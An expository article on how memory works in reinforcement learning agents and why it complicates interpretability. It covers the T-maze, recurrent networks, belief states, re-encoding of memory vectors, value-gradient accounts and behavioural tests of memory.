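# Memory in reinforcement learning agents, and why it makes them harder to interpret

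## Policies with and without memory

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act in an environment by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the image on a game screen, and chooses an action. The environment changes in response and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

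An agent's policy is the rule that turns what the agent has received into an action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, so nobody writes the rule down, and interpretability researchers try to recover it afterwards.

Some agents choose each action using only the current observation. Others also use a memory, which is a list of numbers that the network updates at every step. Memory lets an agent act well in an environment that it can only partly observe. It also makes the agent harder to interpret, because its actions then depend partly on numbers that don't appear in the current observation and may reflect events from hundreds of steps earlier.

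### Full and partial observability

The world state is the full situation of the environment at one moment. If the agent receives the world state, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). MDPs are named after the Markov property, which means that the next world state depends only on the current world state and action. An agent in an MDP can therefore do as well without memory of the past as with it.

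In a partially observed environment, formally a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent's observation depends on the state of the world but may not fully reveal it, so different states can look the same. A memoryless policy chooses actions based only on the current observation, so it must treat these states alike even when they require different actions. To do better, the agent has to use its history, meaning all its observations and actions so far.

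Whether an environment is partially observed depends on what counts as the observation. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* that a single frame of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. Several consecutive frames show both. They considered the 49 Atari games from an earlier study and could identify none that remained partially observed once the agent received the last four frames together.

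### The T-maze

Four frames don't help when the relevant event happened fifty steps ago. Bakker built the T-maze to test this case in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short Term Memory* (2001). The agent starts at one end of a corridor, and the goal is in one of two arms at the other end. A "road sign" at the start shows which arm is correct, but the agent doesn't see the sign again after it leaves.

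Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, formally define the maze. The two layouts, treasure up and treasure down, are equally likely. The agent observes Up or Down at the start, Corridor along the way, and Junction at the end. It receives a reward of 4 for reaching the treasure and −0.1 for a wrong turn or a bump into a wall.

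A memoryless policy finds the treasure at most half the time. Let q be the probability that the policy takes the upper arm when it leaves the junction by one of the two arms. The policy receives the same observation, Junction, in both layouts, so q is the same in both. Its chance of success is at most q when the treasure is up and at most 1 − q when the treasure is down. If the layouts are equally likely, the average is at most ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ for any q, so always going up works as well as choosing an arm by coin toss.

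The policy sees the sign at the start but cannot use that information at the junction. It might wait at the start when the sign reads Down, for example, but without memory it could not tell a late arrival at the junction from an early one. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, a memoryless agent that walks straight to the junction earns 1.95 on average, while an agent that always turns the correct way earns 4.

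One bit of memory is enough to solve the task. The agent sets the bit to 1 if the sign reads Up and to 0 if it reads Down, keeps the bit unchanged while walking along the corridor, and turns up or down at the junction according to its value. This policy is easy to write by hand but much harder to learn, because the agent has to discover that a sign it saw at the first step matters for a reward that arrives only after the last. This difficulty is why researchers still use the task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026) lengthened the corridor from the 10 steps of an existing benchmark to 75 to make the task a real test of long-term memory.

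### How a recurrent policy works

A recurrent policy carries a memory vector from step to step. Write h for the memory vector, o for the observation, a for the action, and a subscript for the time step. Two formulas then describe the agent:

hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

aₜ = π(hₜ)

The update function u combines the old memory vector with the agent's last action and the new observation. The policy π then uses the updated vector to choose the next action. The last action is included because an observation is often ambiguous without it. For example, if a robot sees the same wall twice in a row, its position depends on whether it tried to move in between. In practice, π gives each action a score or a probability, and the agent either takes the highest-rated action or draws one at random in proportion to these numbers.

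The memory vector has a fixed length, but the history grows throughout an episode, so the vector has to summarise it. For example, Stooke, Dalibard and colleagues (2020), in *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used 256 numbers for the recurrent parts of agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes and play laser tag. Theoretical work relates a good summary to the belief, which is the probability distribution over world states given the history.

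The simplest recurrent networks recompute the whole memory vector at every step, and they have trouble learning tasks with long delays. Training traces an error at the junction back through all the earlier updates, and over many steps this signal tends to vanish or blow up. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, avoids the problem with memory cells that keep their content unless something changes it. Each cell is controlled by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. The input gate sets how much new content enters. The forget gate multiplies the old content, so a value of 1 keeps it and a value of 0 clears it. The output gate sets how much of the content reaches the rest of the network. A cell can therefore hold information for many steps without affecting behaviour until its output gate opens. An LSTM passes both its cell contents and its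 gated outputs to the next step, and together they make up the memory vector.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler design. It computes a candidate for the new memory vector and mixes it with the old one:

new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × candidate

Here z is the update gate, and the reset gate controls how much of the old vector goes into the candidate. In the T-maze, a GRU can solve the task by opening the update gate at the sign and nearly closing it in the corridor. The gate has to be very close to 0 there, because if the candidate carries none of the old content, an update gate of 0.1 leaves about half a percent of the stored value after 50 steps, while a gate of 0.001 leaves 95 percent.

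Bakker's LSTM agent learned the T-maze in all ten training runs for every corridor length he tried up to 50, and in fewer runs beyond that. A simpler recurrent network and a table-based agent with one switchable memory bit both began to fail at shorter lengths, though each could in principle have stored the answer. Having no memory is more damaging. In *An Empirical Comparison of Neural Architectures for Reinforcement Learning*, Steckelmacher and Vrancx (2015) put agents in a small grid world and hid part of their position from them. Networks without recurrence failed to learn in nearly every such condition where LSTM and GRU agents succeeded. In the one exception, a memoryless agent learned to go to one side and then move up and down at random until it reached the goal.

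Training optimizes the agent's rewards and does not directly constrain what the numbers in the memory vector mean. Stooke and colleagues note that the vector "may assume somewhat arbitrary values", so they applied an extra training signal to the agent's action probabilities instead of the vector. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) went further by giving the recurrent part of the network random weights, freezing it, and training only the layers around it. In one GRU agent, this left about 332,000 of 1.12 million weights to train. The agents with frozen networks could recall information over hundreds of steps and matched fully trained agents in most tasks.

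The result has limits, since Wang and colleagues also cite earlier agents with frozen memories that failed at counting tasks. But a random recurrent network retains much of the history merely because its inputs leave traces. Finding a piece of information in an agent's memory vector is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned to store it, and even weaker evidence that the agent acts on it.

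### Stacked frames and stored histories

Recurrence has two main alternatives. The older one is frame stacking, in which the agent receives its last few observations together as one input. The deep Q-network, which made Atari games a standard test of reinforcement learning, used a stack of four frames. Such an agent still computes its action from a fixed, visible input, so it can be explained as a memoryless policy with a wider observation. However, the stack must be long enough to reach back to whatever the agent needs to remember. In a T-maze with a 50-step corridor, it must hold 51 observations to include both the sign and the junction, and nearly all of them are identical pictures of the corridor. Adaptive Stacking, the method of *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), lets the agent learn which observations to keep. In T-maze tasks it matched agents with an ideal memory while storing far less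 than a full window.

In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone compared frame stacking with recurrence. Their deep recurrent Q-network replaced one layer of the deep Q-network with an LSTM of the same size and received one frame at a time. Bakker had combined LSTM with reinforcement learning fourteen years earlier, but on tasks with a handful of input numbers rather than raw screen images. Hausknecht and Stone tested their network on Flickering Pong, in which the screen goes blank at random half the time, and it played well even though no single frame showed the ball's velocity. On nine ordinary Atari games, the two designs performed about equally well overall. The recurrent agent scored higher on Frostbite (2,875 to 519) and lower on Beam Rider (3,269 to 6,923). They concluded that recurrence gives no systematic advantage when both agents have the same length of history to learn from. However, when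 they trained both agents on normal screens and then made the screens flicker, the recurrent agent lost less of its score.

They also looked for the frame sequences that most strongly activated single units of the LSTM, and found units that responded when the player missed the ball or when the ball bounced off a wall. This early attempt to read a game-playing agent's memory matched units with events on the screen, but did not establish what effect any of those units had on the paddle's movement.

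Attention is a newer alternative to recurrence, and Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, rely on it. An attention-based agent keeps a record of past steps as separate entries. At each new step it compares the present with every entry and forms a weighted mixture of the best matches. In the T-maze, the agent would look up the sign at the junction instead of carrying a bit down the corridor. The computation grows with the square of the record's length, whereas a recurrent agent does the same amount of work at every step. According to *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Transformers have had a more modest effect in reinforcement learning than in other fields because of this computation and their lack of recurrence. For someone interpreting the agent, the difference is that a stack or a record keeps past steps separate,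 while a recurrent network blends them all into one vector.

### Explaining a policy without memory

Research on the video game CoinRun is a good example of what an explanation can achieve when an agent has no memory. The player runs and jumps from left to right past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin. Interpretability researchers trained an agent on the game for about 2 billion steps. Its network received one image of 64 by 64 pixels and had no recurrent part, so that the researchers would never have to visualise several frames at once. The game painted the player's speed into a corner of the image, so the agent could read motion from a single frame.

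Besides action probabilities, the network produced a value estimate, roughly the chance that the agent would finish the level. The researchers used a technique called integrated gradients to divide this estimate among the activations of an inner layer. The shares add up to the difference between the estimate for the current frame and the estimate the network gives when that layer's activations are all zero. The researchers then grouped the shares into a few recurring patterns, several of which matched recognizable things, such as buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left. Overlaying the patterns on the frame shows which objects raised the estimate and which lowered it.

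The tool let the researchers trace unusual behavior to its cause. The estimate once jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network had misclassified a curved shape in the background as a coin. The agent failed about one level in 200, and what the frame showed or left out usually explained these failures too. In one case, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the player was in mid-air. The agent drifted towards the hidden saw, which came back into view too late to avoid.

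The researchers also tested their interpretation by editing the network's weights to erase the buzzsaw pattern and running the agent on 10,000 levels. Failures at buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent of levels, while failures at enemies moving left stayed at 0.16 percent, so the pattern clearly affected behaviour. The agent also had other ways of detecting saws, since the unedited agent's failure rate at them was even higher, about 32 percent of levels, when the researchers made the saws invisible.

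### The same observation, different actions

When a trained recurrent agent reaches the junction of the T-maze, it gets the same observation whether the treasure is up or down, yet it turns up in the first case and down in the second. A map of which parts of the observation mattered would highlight the junction in both cases, which could explain why the agent turns but not why it chooses one direction over the other.

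An agent has memory if its action probabilities for the same observation depend on the history. In the T-maze, they depend on a sign that the agent passed at the first step. Different actions on the same observation alone do not prove memory, because a memoryless policy that draws its actions at random can also go up one time and down the next.

Substituting the update into the action rule gives aₜ = π(u(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)), in which the observation is one of three inputs. The method from CoinRun still runs on such a network, but it now assigns some of the credit for an action to hₜ₋₁. Credit assigned to part of an image can be matched to a saw or a coin, but a person cannot recognise anything in the 112th number of a memory vector, which itself depends on every earlier step. Memory also makes the results of edits harder to interpret. If an experimenter makes the T-maze agent blind to the road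 sign when it is halfway down the corridor, its behaviour will not change, because the bit is already stored in memory.

The CoinRun paper lists the interpretation of memory among its open questions. Interpreting an agent's memory requires identifying what the stored numbers represent and showing that the agent's actions depend on them. For the T-maze, that would mean finding the stored bit, flipping it just before the junction, and seeing the agent turn the other way.

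## What a memory vector must hold, in theory

One bit of memory is enough to solve the T-maze because the road sign is always right. If signs were sometimes wrong, the agent would have to weigh several of them, and a bit that recorded only the latest one would lose useful evidence. The theory of partially observed environments defines exactly what a memory needs to hold in such cases, starting from the belief.

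### The belief and its update

Write b(s) for the probability that the belief gives to world state s after the history so far. When the agent takes action a and then receives observation o, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | b, a)

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′, and O(o | s′) is the probability of observing o in s′. The sum gives the probability of each new state after the action, before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by O then favours the states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

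*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a small example with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the other three look the same. The agent can move east or west. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and an agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. At first the agent is equally likely to be in squares 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief over the four squares is now 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74.

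The agent has received the same picture every time, but it can now infer that it is probably at the east end. An agent in square 2 would usually have reached the goal by moving east, so each time the agent moves east and doesn't see the goal, square 2 becomes less likely.

Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a simpler memory, holding only the most probable world state, isn't enough in general because it doesn't record how unsure the agent is. An agent that is lost, for example, may do best to look for a landmark or ask for directions.

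### Why the belief is enough

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the history that keeps everything needed for a stated purpose. The proof that the belief is sufficient for acting optimally goes back to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965).

The expected immediate reward for action a is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), where b(s) is the probability the agent assigns to being in state s and R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s. This sum depends on the history only through the belief b. The belief and the action also determine the probability of each possible observation, and together with the observation they determine the next belief. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore offer the same expected immediate rewards and the same chances of reaching each later belief. By working backwards from the last step of an episode, we can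 show that each action's best achievable expected total reward is the same after either history, so knowing more about the past could not improve the agent's choice.

Treating beliefs as states turns a partially observed problem into an MDP. An agent that updates its belief correctly and follows an optimal policy for this MDP also acts optimally in the original environment.

Summaries other than the belief can also work. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) uses the term information state for any summary that is sufficient to evaluate expected reward and to predict its own next value. The belief meets both conditions. A recurrent agent's memory vector resembles the belief in that each new value is computed from the old value, an action and an observation. But updating a memory this way does not guarantee that it meets either condition. A memory that holds only the latest observation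 also fits this description, and it fails in the T-maze.

Computing the belief exactly also requires T and O, which a reinforcement learning agent doesn't receive, and is usually impractical when there are very many world states. The theory therefore shows that the belief would be enough for optimal action, but not that training produces it. Lambrechts and colleagues did, however, find information about the belief in the memory vectors of trained networks.

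### A T-maze with unreliable signs

Suppose the agent passes several signs in the corridor and sees each one once. Each sign is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the treasure is equally likely to be up or down. Since the layout never changes, the prediction step leaves the probabilities of up and down unchanged, and only the observations update them.

Let b be the probability that the treasure is up. The odds, b ÷ (1 − b), start at 1. An Up sign is four times as likely when the treasure is up as when it is down (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds by 4, and a Down sign divides them by 4. Taking the natural logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so each Up sign adds ln 4 ≈ 1.386 to the log-odds and each Down sign subtracts the same amount.

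| Signs so far | Log-odds | Odds | Probability that the treasure is up |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| up | 1.386 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| up, up | 2.773 | 16 to 1 | 16/17 = 0.94 |
| up, up, down | 1.386 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |

The agent has the same belief about the treasure after "up, up, down" as after a single "up", and the order of the signs makes no difference. Ten signs can form 1,024 sequences but only 11 sums. The agent can therefore store a running sum instead of the whole history of signs, and update it with a single addition after each new sign.

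### The same memory in different numbers

Two agents could behave identically in this maze while storing different numbers. One could store the log-odds, add or subtract 1.386 at each sign, and go up at the junction if the total was positive. The other could store the probability b, update it with Bayes' rule, and go up if b was above one half.

The same trick works for any recurrent policy. Take any invertible function f, meaning one that a second function f⁻¹ can undo, and store f(h) instead of the memory vector h. Write m for the new vector, and adjust the update and the readout, which is the rule that turns the vector into an action:

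mₜ = f(u(f⁻¹(mₜ₋₁), aₜ₋₁, oₜ))

aₜ = π(f⁻¹(mₜ))

At each step, the new agent decodes its previous vector, updates it as the original agent would, and encodes the result. If it starts with the original agent's starting vector, encoded with f, then mₜ = f(hₜ) at every step, so both agents choose the same actions after every history and no behavioural test can distinguish them.

A single coordinate of a memory vector need not have a meaning of its own, because re-encoding can spread a quantity across all the coordinates. One agent might store the number of Up signs in one coordinate and the number of Down signs in another. A second might store their total and their difference. A third might store 0.6 × ups + 0.8 × downs in one coordinate and 0.8 × ups − 0.6 × downs in the other. All three can recover the same counts and act on them in the same way, but neither of the third agent's coordinates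 corresponds to anything a person would think to look for.

Real networks can't use every re-encoding. The gates of a GRU multiply each coordinate separately, so mixing the coordinates generally produces an agent that no GRU of the same size can match. The design of the network may therefore make some coordinates more natural than others. But whether two histories lead to the same vector does not depend on the encoding. A finding that an agent's memory separates "up, up" from "up" holds under every re-encoding, unlike a finding that the 112th number rises when the agent sees an Up sign.

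### Content the agent doesn't need

A sufficient summary can be much larger than necessary. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) notes that the complete history is an information state, because it loses nothing. In the noisy T-maze, a memory that held every sign in order would let the agent play perfectly. A researcher could read off the third sign with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the memory vector, even though the agent would use that sign only for its contribution to the sum.

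The belief can also hold more than the agent needs. The world state of the T-maze includes the agent's position, so the full belief covers how far along the corridor the agent has come. A good policy can ignore this, because the agent can walk on when it sees the corridor and turn when it sees the junction.

How much of a belief an agent can discard depends on the decisions it faces. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) studies a choice between two actions that each lead to an uncertain point in a plane, where the cost is the squared distance from a goal. Call the two outcomes X and Y and the goal z. Expanding the squares gives the difference between the two expected costs:

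E|X − z|² − E|Y − z|² = (E|X|² − E|Y|²) − 2z · (E[X] − E[Y])

The first bracket is one number and the second is a pair of coordinates. Those three numbers determine which action is better for any goal, however complicated the two distributions are. An agent built for this task could forget everything else about its belief and still choose correctly.

A memory vector may contain more than a minimal summary of the past, because even an untrained recurrent network retains traces of its inputs, and some agents use part of the vector as working space for computing plans. Training for reward does not by itself remove this surplus.

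### Content that matters only later

At the junction, the agent should go up if the treasure is more likely to be up. Let b be the probability that it is. With a reward of 4 for the treasure and −0.1 for a wrong turn, the expected reward is 4.1b − 0.1 for turning up and 4 − 4.1b for turning down. Plotted against b, these are straight lines that cross at b = ½. The best achievable expected reward is the higher of the two, so it forms a V with its lowest point, 1.95, where the agent is least certain.

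Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, proved that this shape is general. With a fixed number of steps left, the best achievable reward is a convex function of the belief made up of flat pieces. Each piece comes from a plan, as Kaelbling and colleagues explain. A plan specifies an action for now and a further action for every observation that might follow, and its expected reward is a linear function of the belief. The best plan changes only at the edges between pieces, so the space of beliefs divides into regions, and the same plan is best throughout each region.

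At the junction of the noisy T-maze, the sign of the log-odds determines which of two regions the agent is in. Totals of 1.386 and 4.159 both lead to an upward turn. In the corridor, the size of the total also matters. Suppose one agent is one Up sign ahead and another is three ahead, and both then see two Down signs. The first ends at −1.386 and should turn down, while the second ends at 1.386 and should turn up. The difference between their memories had no effect on their actions in the corridor, where both moved forward.

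How precisely the agent must store the total depends on how many signs are left. If only two remain, the agent doesn't need to distinguish a lead of three Up signs from a lead of four, because two Down signs can't reverse either lead.

The size of the running sum can also affect the present action if the task gives the agent more options. Suppose the agent could give up 0.1 of reward at the junction to see another sign. With a sum of zero, one more sign would raise its expected reward from 1.95 to 3.18, so it should look. If Up is three signs ahead, b is 64/65, and even complete certainty would add only 0.06, so the agent should turn at once. The agent needs the same running sum in both versions of the maze, but the sum's size shows in its behavior at the junction only in the second.

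*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) formalizes this relation in a set of theorems. An agent bets on future events, and its regret is how much less reward it earns than it would with the best possible bets. If the bets are varied enough to separate histories that imply different predictions, an agent with low average regret must represent those histories differently in its memory. If it merged them, it would lose reward whatever actions it chose.

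How much the bets reveal about the agent's probabilities depends on the odds. With even-money bets, the agent only has to know which outcome is more likely, and the paper proves that its probabilities generally can't be recovered from these bets. They can be recovered by offering the same bet at many different odds. In the noisy T-maze, an agent that has seen "up" and one that has seen "up, up" would both bet on up at even money, but only the second should accept a bet that needs a probability of up above 0.9 to pay off on average. The turn at the junction is like an even-money bet, so an agent can turn correctly whether or not its memory still holds its confidence.

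In the corridor, editing a memory vector to find out what it does can mislead an experimenter. Changing a lead of three to a lead of one would not change the agent's next action, so an experimenter who checked only that action would wrongly conclude that the agent did not use the number. The edit would affect behavior only at the junction, and only after certain signs.

### Memory as a value gradient

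Most researchers describe a recurrent policy's memory as an approximate belief. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that when an agent controls a continuous system such as a robot, its memory vector needs to hold only the part of the belief that the best action depends on. They argue that this part is a gradient.

The argument uses Pontryagin's minimum principle, a classic result in control theory. In this setting, the agent minimizes a cost instead of maximizing a reward. Let V(x) be the lowest total cost remaining from state x. The co-state λ is the gradient of V. It has one number for each coordinate of x, which measures how fast V changes as that coordinate increases.

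According to the principle, the best action minimizes the cost being paid now plus λ times the rate at which the state is changing. Take a system with one coordinate, in which action a pushes x at rate ka and effort costs ½ca². The part of the total that depends on the action is ½ca² + λka, and its minimum is at

a = −kλ ÷ c

The agent should push in the direction that lowers the remaining cost, harder if the slope is steep and more gently if effort is heavily penalized. It needs no information about V other than λ.

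The co-state's rate of change is a matrix times the co-state plus another term. Leeftink and colleagues observe that some recurrent networks update their memory in the same way, using a matrix and an added term that may both depend on the current observation and action but not on the old memory vector. They call such agents co-state policies. LSTMs and GRUs are not co-state policies because their gates depend on the old memory vector. The class does include minLSTM and minGRU, which are simplified versions without that dependence, and two newer designs, the LRU and S6.

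Leeftink and colleagues prove that a co-state policy can act optimally with a memory vector that is a fixed linear transformation of the co-state. The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state and that the network's terms match those of the control problem. For partial observation, their one exact result is for a linear system with quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. The belief is then a bell curve whose spread settles to a constant, so its mean x̂ is a sufficient statistic. The corresponding memory vector is h = Px̂, where P is a fixed invertible matrix. Either vector can be computed from the other, so in this case the belief account and the gradient account describe the same memory in two encodings. Leeftink and colleagues call the two readings "nested rather than opposed".

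To separate the accounts, the researchers needed a system whose co-state is not simply a linear function of its state. They chose the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a simplified nerve cell model with two variables, a voltage and a slower recovery variable. The system oscillates when left alone, and the agent had to bring it to rest. It saw only the voltage and had to infer the recovery variable from the history. The researchers numerically computed 500 optimal trajectories, including the co-state at each step, and trained six types of recurrent network ten times each. They ran the trained agents from the same starting points and fitted a linear probe to predict the optimal co-state from the 64 numbers in the memory vector.

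The probe's score is R², the share of the co-state's variation that the probe predicts on trajectories it was not fitted to. A high score alone would prove little, because a linear model given the true state reaches 0.870 on the optimal trajectories. A memory that stored just the two state variables, perfectly and in plain form, would score the same. Leeftink and colleagues therefore compared every score with the score from the true state, which they recalculated for the states each agent visited.

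They also trained a second set of agents with an added objective. During training, a separate network called the critic estimates future reward. The added objective trains the agent's network to make a linear function of its memory vector match the gradient of this estimate with respect to the observation.

| Network | R², reward only | Against ceiling | R², added objective | Against ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
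| LSTM | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.932 | +0.066 |
| GRU | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.950 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | 0.885 | +0.024 | 0.915 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | 0.864 | +0.003 | 0.920 | +0.060 |
| LRU | 0.865 | +0.008 | 0.867 | +0.033 |
| S6 | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.920 | +0.060 |

When trained on reward alone, only S6 clearly exceeded the ceiling. The other networks' memory vectors contained no more information about the co-state than a linear probe could read from the state itself. With the added objective, every network except the LRU clearly exceeded the ceiling. The GRU scored highest even though it is not a co-state policy, so the training objective mattered more than the type of network. The added objective also helped the memory track the state. For the LSTM, the probe's score for the two state variables rose from 0.810 to 0.971.

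Leeftink and colleagues conclude from the scores above the ceiling that state estimation alone does not explain what these memories hold. The re-encoding argument supports a narrower reading, because the true state and the time remaining together determine the optimal co-state in this task, so a memory that records both already contains the co-state in some form. The ceiling is the score a linear probe can reach from the untransformed state variables. A memory that stored nonlinear functions of those variables could exceed it without holding any more information about the world. The experiment therefore shows that the added objective made the co-state easier to decode, but not whether the agents had previously lacked the information or had stored it in a form that was harder to decode. It also did not test whether changing the decoded quantity would change the agent's actions.

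The added objective also raised returns for a simulated running cheetah whose velocity the agent could not observe and for two simulated humanoid robots, although agents with S6 memories gained little on the humanoids. The value gradient is therefore a useful training signal, but these gains are not evidence that agents trained without the added objective rely on value gradients.

The account also applies to fewer problems than the belief does. It requires a cost function that changes smoothly with the state, and this condition fails when a robot's foot hits the ground. It also fails in the T-maze, where the treasure is either up or down, so no gradient can be taken with respect to its location.

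## Behavioural tests of whether and where an agent remembers

The most direct way to test an agent for memory is to give it the same observation after two different histories and check whether its action probabilities differ. This doesn't require looking at the memory vector.

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that can rewind an episode, change one thing and run a new branch from that point. The simulator also fixes the random numbers that the agent and the environment use, so any difference between two branches comes from the change.

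Many experiments use a looser version of the test, in which the experimenter changes the cue at the start of an episode, lets the agent run, and checks its choice at the end. If the choice follows the cue, information about the cue has reached the junction, but the memory vector may not have carried it. The agent may have arrived at a different spot, or left different marks on the way, depending on the cue. The final observation would then differ between the two cases, and an agent with no memory vector could tell them apart.

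The T-maze from the earlier sections rules this out because its junction looks the same in both layouts, but a T-maze with a wider corridor does not rule it out.

### Pushing an agent across the corridor

Déletang and colleagues built a T-maze whose corridor is wide enough for the agent to walk along either side. A patch of grass at the start means the reward is at the left end, and sand means it is at the right. The agent sees only the tiles directly around it, so the patch soon drops out of view. One agent had an LSTM, and the other was a convolutional network with no memory.

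Both agents nearly always reached the correct end of the corridor, and each walked on the side that matched the cue in at least 98 percent of undisturbed runs. An agent's position halfway along therefore carried almost the same information as the cue, so observation alone could not show which of the two guided the final turn.

To tell them apart, the experimenters pushed the agent to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor and then let it continue. An agent that remembers the cue should cross back, while one that relies on the nearest wall should carry on to the wrong end.

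| Estimated probability of reaching the correct end | Agent with LSTM | Agent without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass, pushed to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand, pushed to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The estimates start from a flat prior, so they stay slightly below 1 even for an agent that never fails. The agent without memory went to the wrong end in nearly every run, as we would expect if its position had replaced the cue. An agent that was merely confused would have picked the correct end about half the time.

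Déletang and colleagues express the test as a causal diagram. The cue can affect the final choice through the agent's internal memory or through the agent's position. The push sets the position, which removes the second route. If the choice still follows the cue, the agent must be using its internal memory.

The LSTM agent could also have read the cue from its position, but when position and memory disagreed, it followed its memory. This makes it the more instructive case for interpretation, because it shows that information in the world, like information in a memory vector, may have no effect on what the agent does.

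The test has two limits. First, the experimenters had to guess that the agent might use the wall, and a sideways push would not disturb a cue stored in another way, such as the time of arrival. Second, an agent that fails the test may also hold the cue internally but give the wall more weight. Here the architectures resolved this ambiguity, because one agent had no internal memory. The experiment is therefore best read as a check of the method on two agents whose results the researchers could largely predict.

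### Telling the time by moving

An agent can also store a quantity in its own movements. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) let agents control where they looked on a screen. A red cue flashed, and between 10 and 100 frames later a yellow cue flashed. The agent then had to wait the same length of time before looking at a target.

An LSTM agent learned the task almost perfectly, including for intervals it had not seen in training. An agent without recurrence also learned it, but more slowly and less accurately. After the red cue, this agent moved its gaze along a fixed path. When the yellow cue flashed, it left that path and followed another one to the target. It got further along the first path when the interval was longer, so its gaze position recorded how much time had passed. The LSTM agent kept its gaze near the centre during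 the first interval, then moved it steadily so that it reached the target at the right time.

Deverett and colleagues did not push the gaze off its path, so their study has no counterpart to the wall experiment. But the network had no internal state that lasted from one frame to the next, and the gaze path is a plausible explanation of how it kept track of time without one.

### Marks in the world

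Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) give a formal account of memory outside the agent in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other observation earlier. In their example, a reader folds down the corner of a page. When she sees the fold again, she knows she must have seen the page unfolded before.

In the T-maze, Junction is an artifact of Corridor, because the agent can't reach the junction without walking along the corridor. It is not an artifact of Up, because the agent also reaches the junction when the sign reads Down.

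Their main theorem concerns a history H that contains an artifact and more than one observation. It states that some sequence H′ with one observation fewer is just as informative about the next observation:

I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. To prove the theorem, delete the earlier observation that the artifact guarantees, which the agent made k steps ago. The information in the full history then splits into two parts:

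I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′) + I(Oₜ₊₁; Oₜ₋ₖ | H′)

The last term is the information that the deleted observation adds once H′ is known. It is zero because H′ still contains the artifact, which determines what the deleted observation was.

The proof requires an artifact that establishes what the agent saw at a particular earlier step, not just that something happened at some time. The theorem also concerns the length of a record rather than its usefulness. Deleting a Corridor entry from a T-maze history shortens it, but the agent still needs its one bit about the sign. Finally, the definition requires certainty. The memoryless agent in the wide corridor walked on the matching side in about 99 percent of runs, so its position was not strictly an artifact of the cue, although the agent's choice depended on almost nothing else. Martin and colleagues leave such partly reliable marks to future work.

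In the experiments, an agent counts as externalizing memory if no agent of the same design, with the same capacity or less, could reach its reward once the artifacts are gone. Capacity means the number of learnable weights, not the size of a memory vector. In practice, the researchers looked for cases where a smaller agent with visible marks did at least as well as a larger agent without them.

The agents had to find a goal in a grid of 13 by 13 cells. They saw only the cells around them and acted on the current observation alone. When the experimenters drew the shortest path on the floor, a linear agent with 16 weights per action collected an average total reward of 6,467. Without the path, an agent of that size collected 184, and one with 64 weights per action collected 1,921. Deep Q-networks of most sizes also collected more reward with the path. Random paths and geometric landmarks helped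 some agents too, so the benefit did not come only from following a line to the goal.

In those cases the experimenters had made the marks, which recorded nothing about the agent's own past. In a further experiment, the agent's movements left a trail that slowly faded, and the reward did not encourage the agent to leave or use it. An agent with 256 weights per action scored 7,599 with the trail and 6,842 without it. With the trail, it also beat the 400-weight agent without one, which meets the test for externalized memory. That was an easy comparison, however, because the 400-weight agent had scored only 6,434, less than the 256-weight agent scored without a trail.

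Two features of the design limit what these results show about memory. The linear agents with fewer weights also had a smaller view, so the effects of capacity and view size can't be separated. More importantly, every cell had its own faint pattern, so an agent could work out its location from its current view, and in principle a memoryless policy could reach the goal without any marks. The marks made a good policy easier to represent, but they did not supply information about the past that the agent needed and could not otherwise see. The wide corridor and the timing task provide better evidence of that kind of memory.

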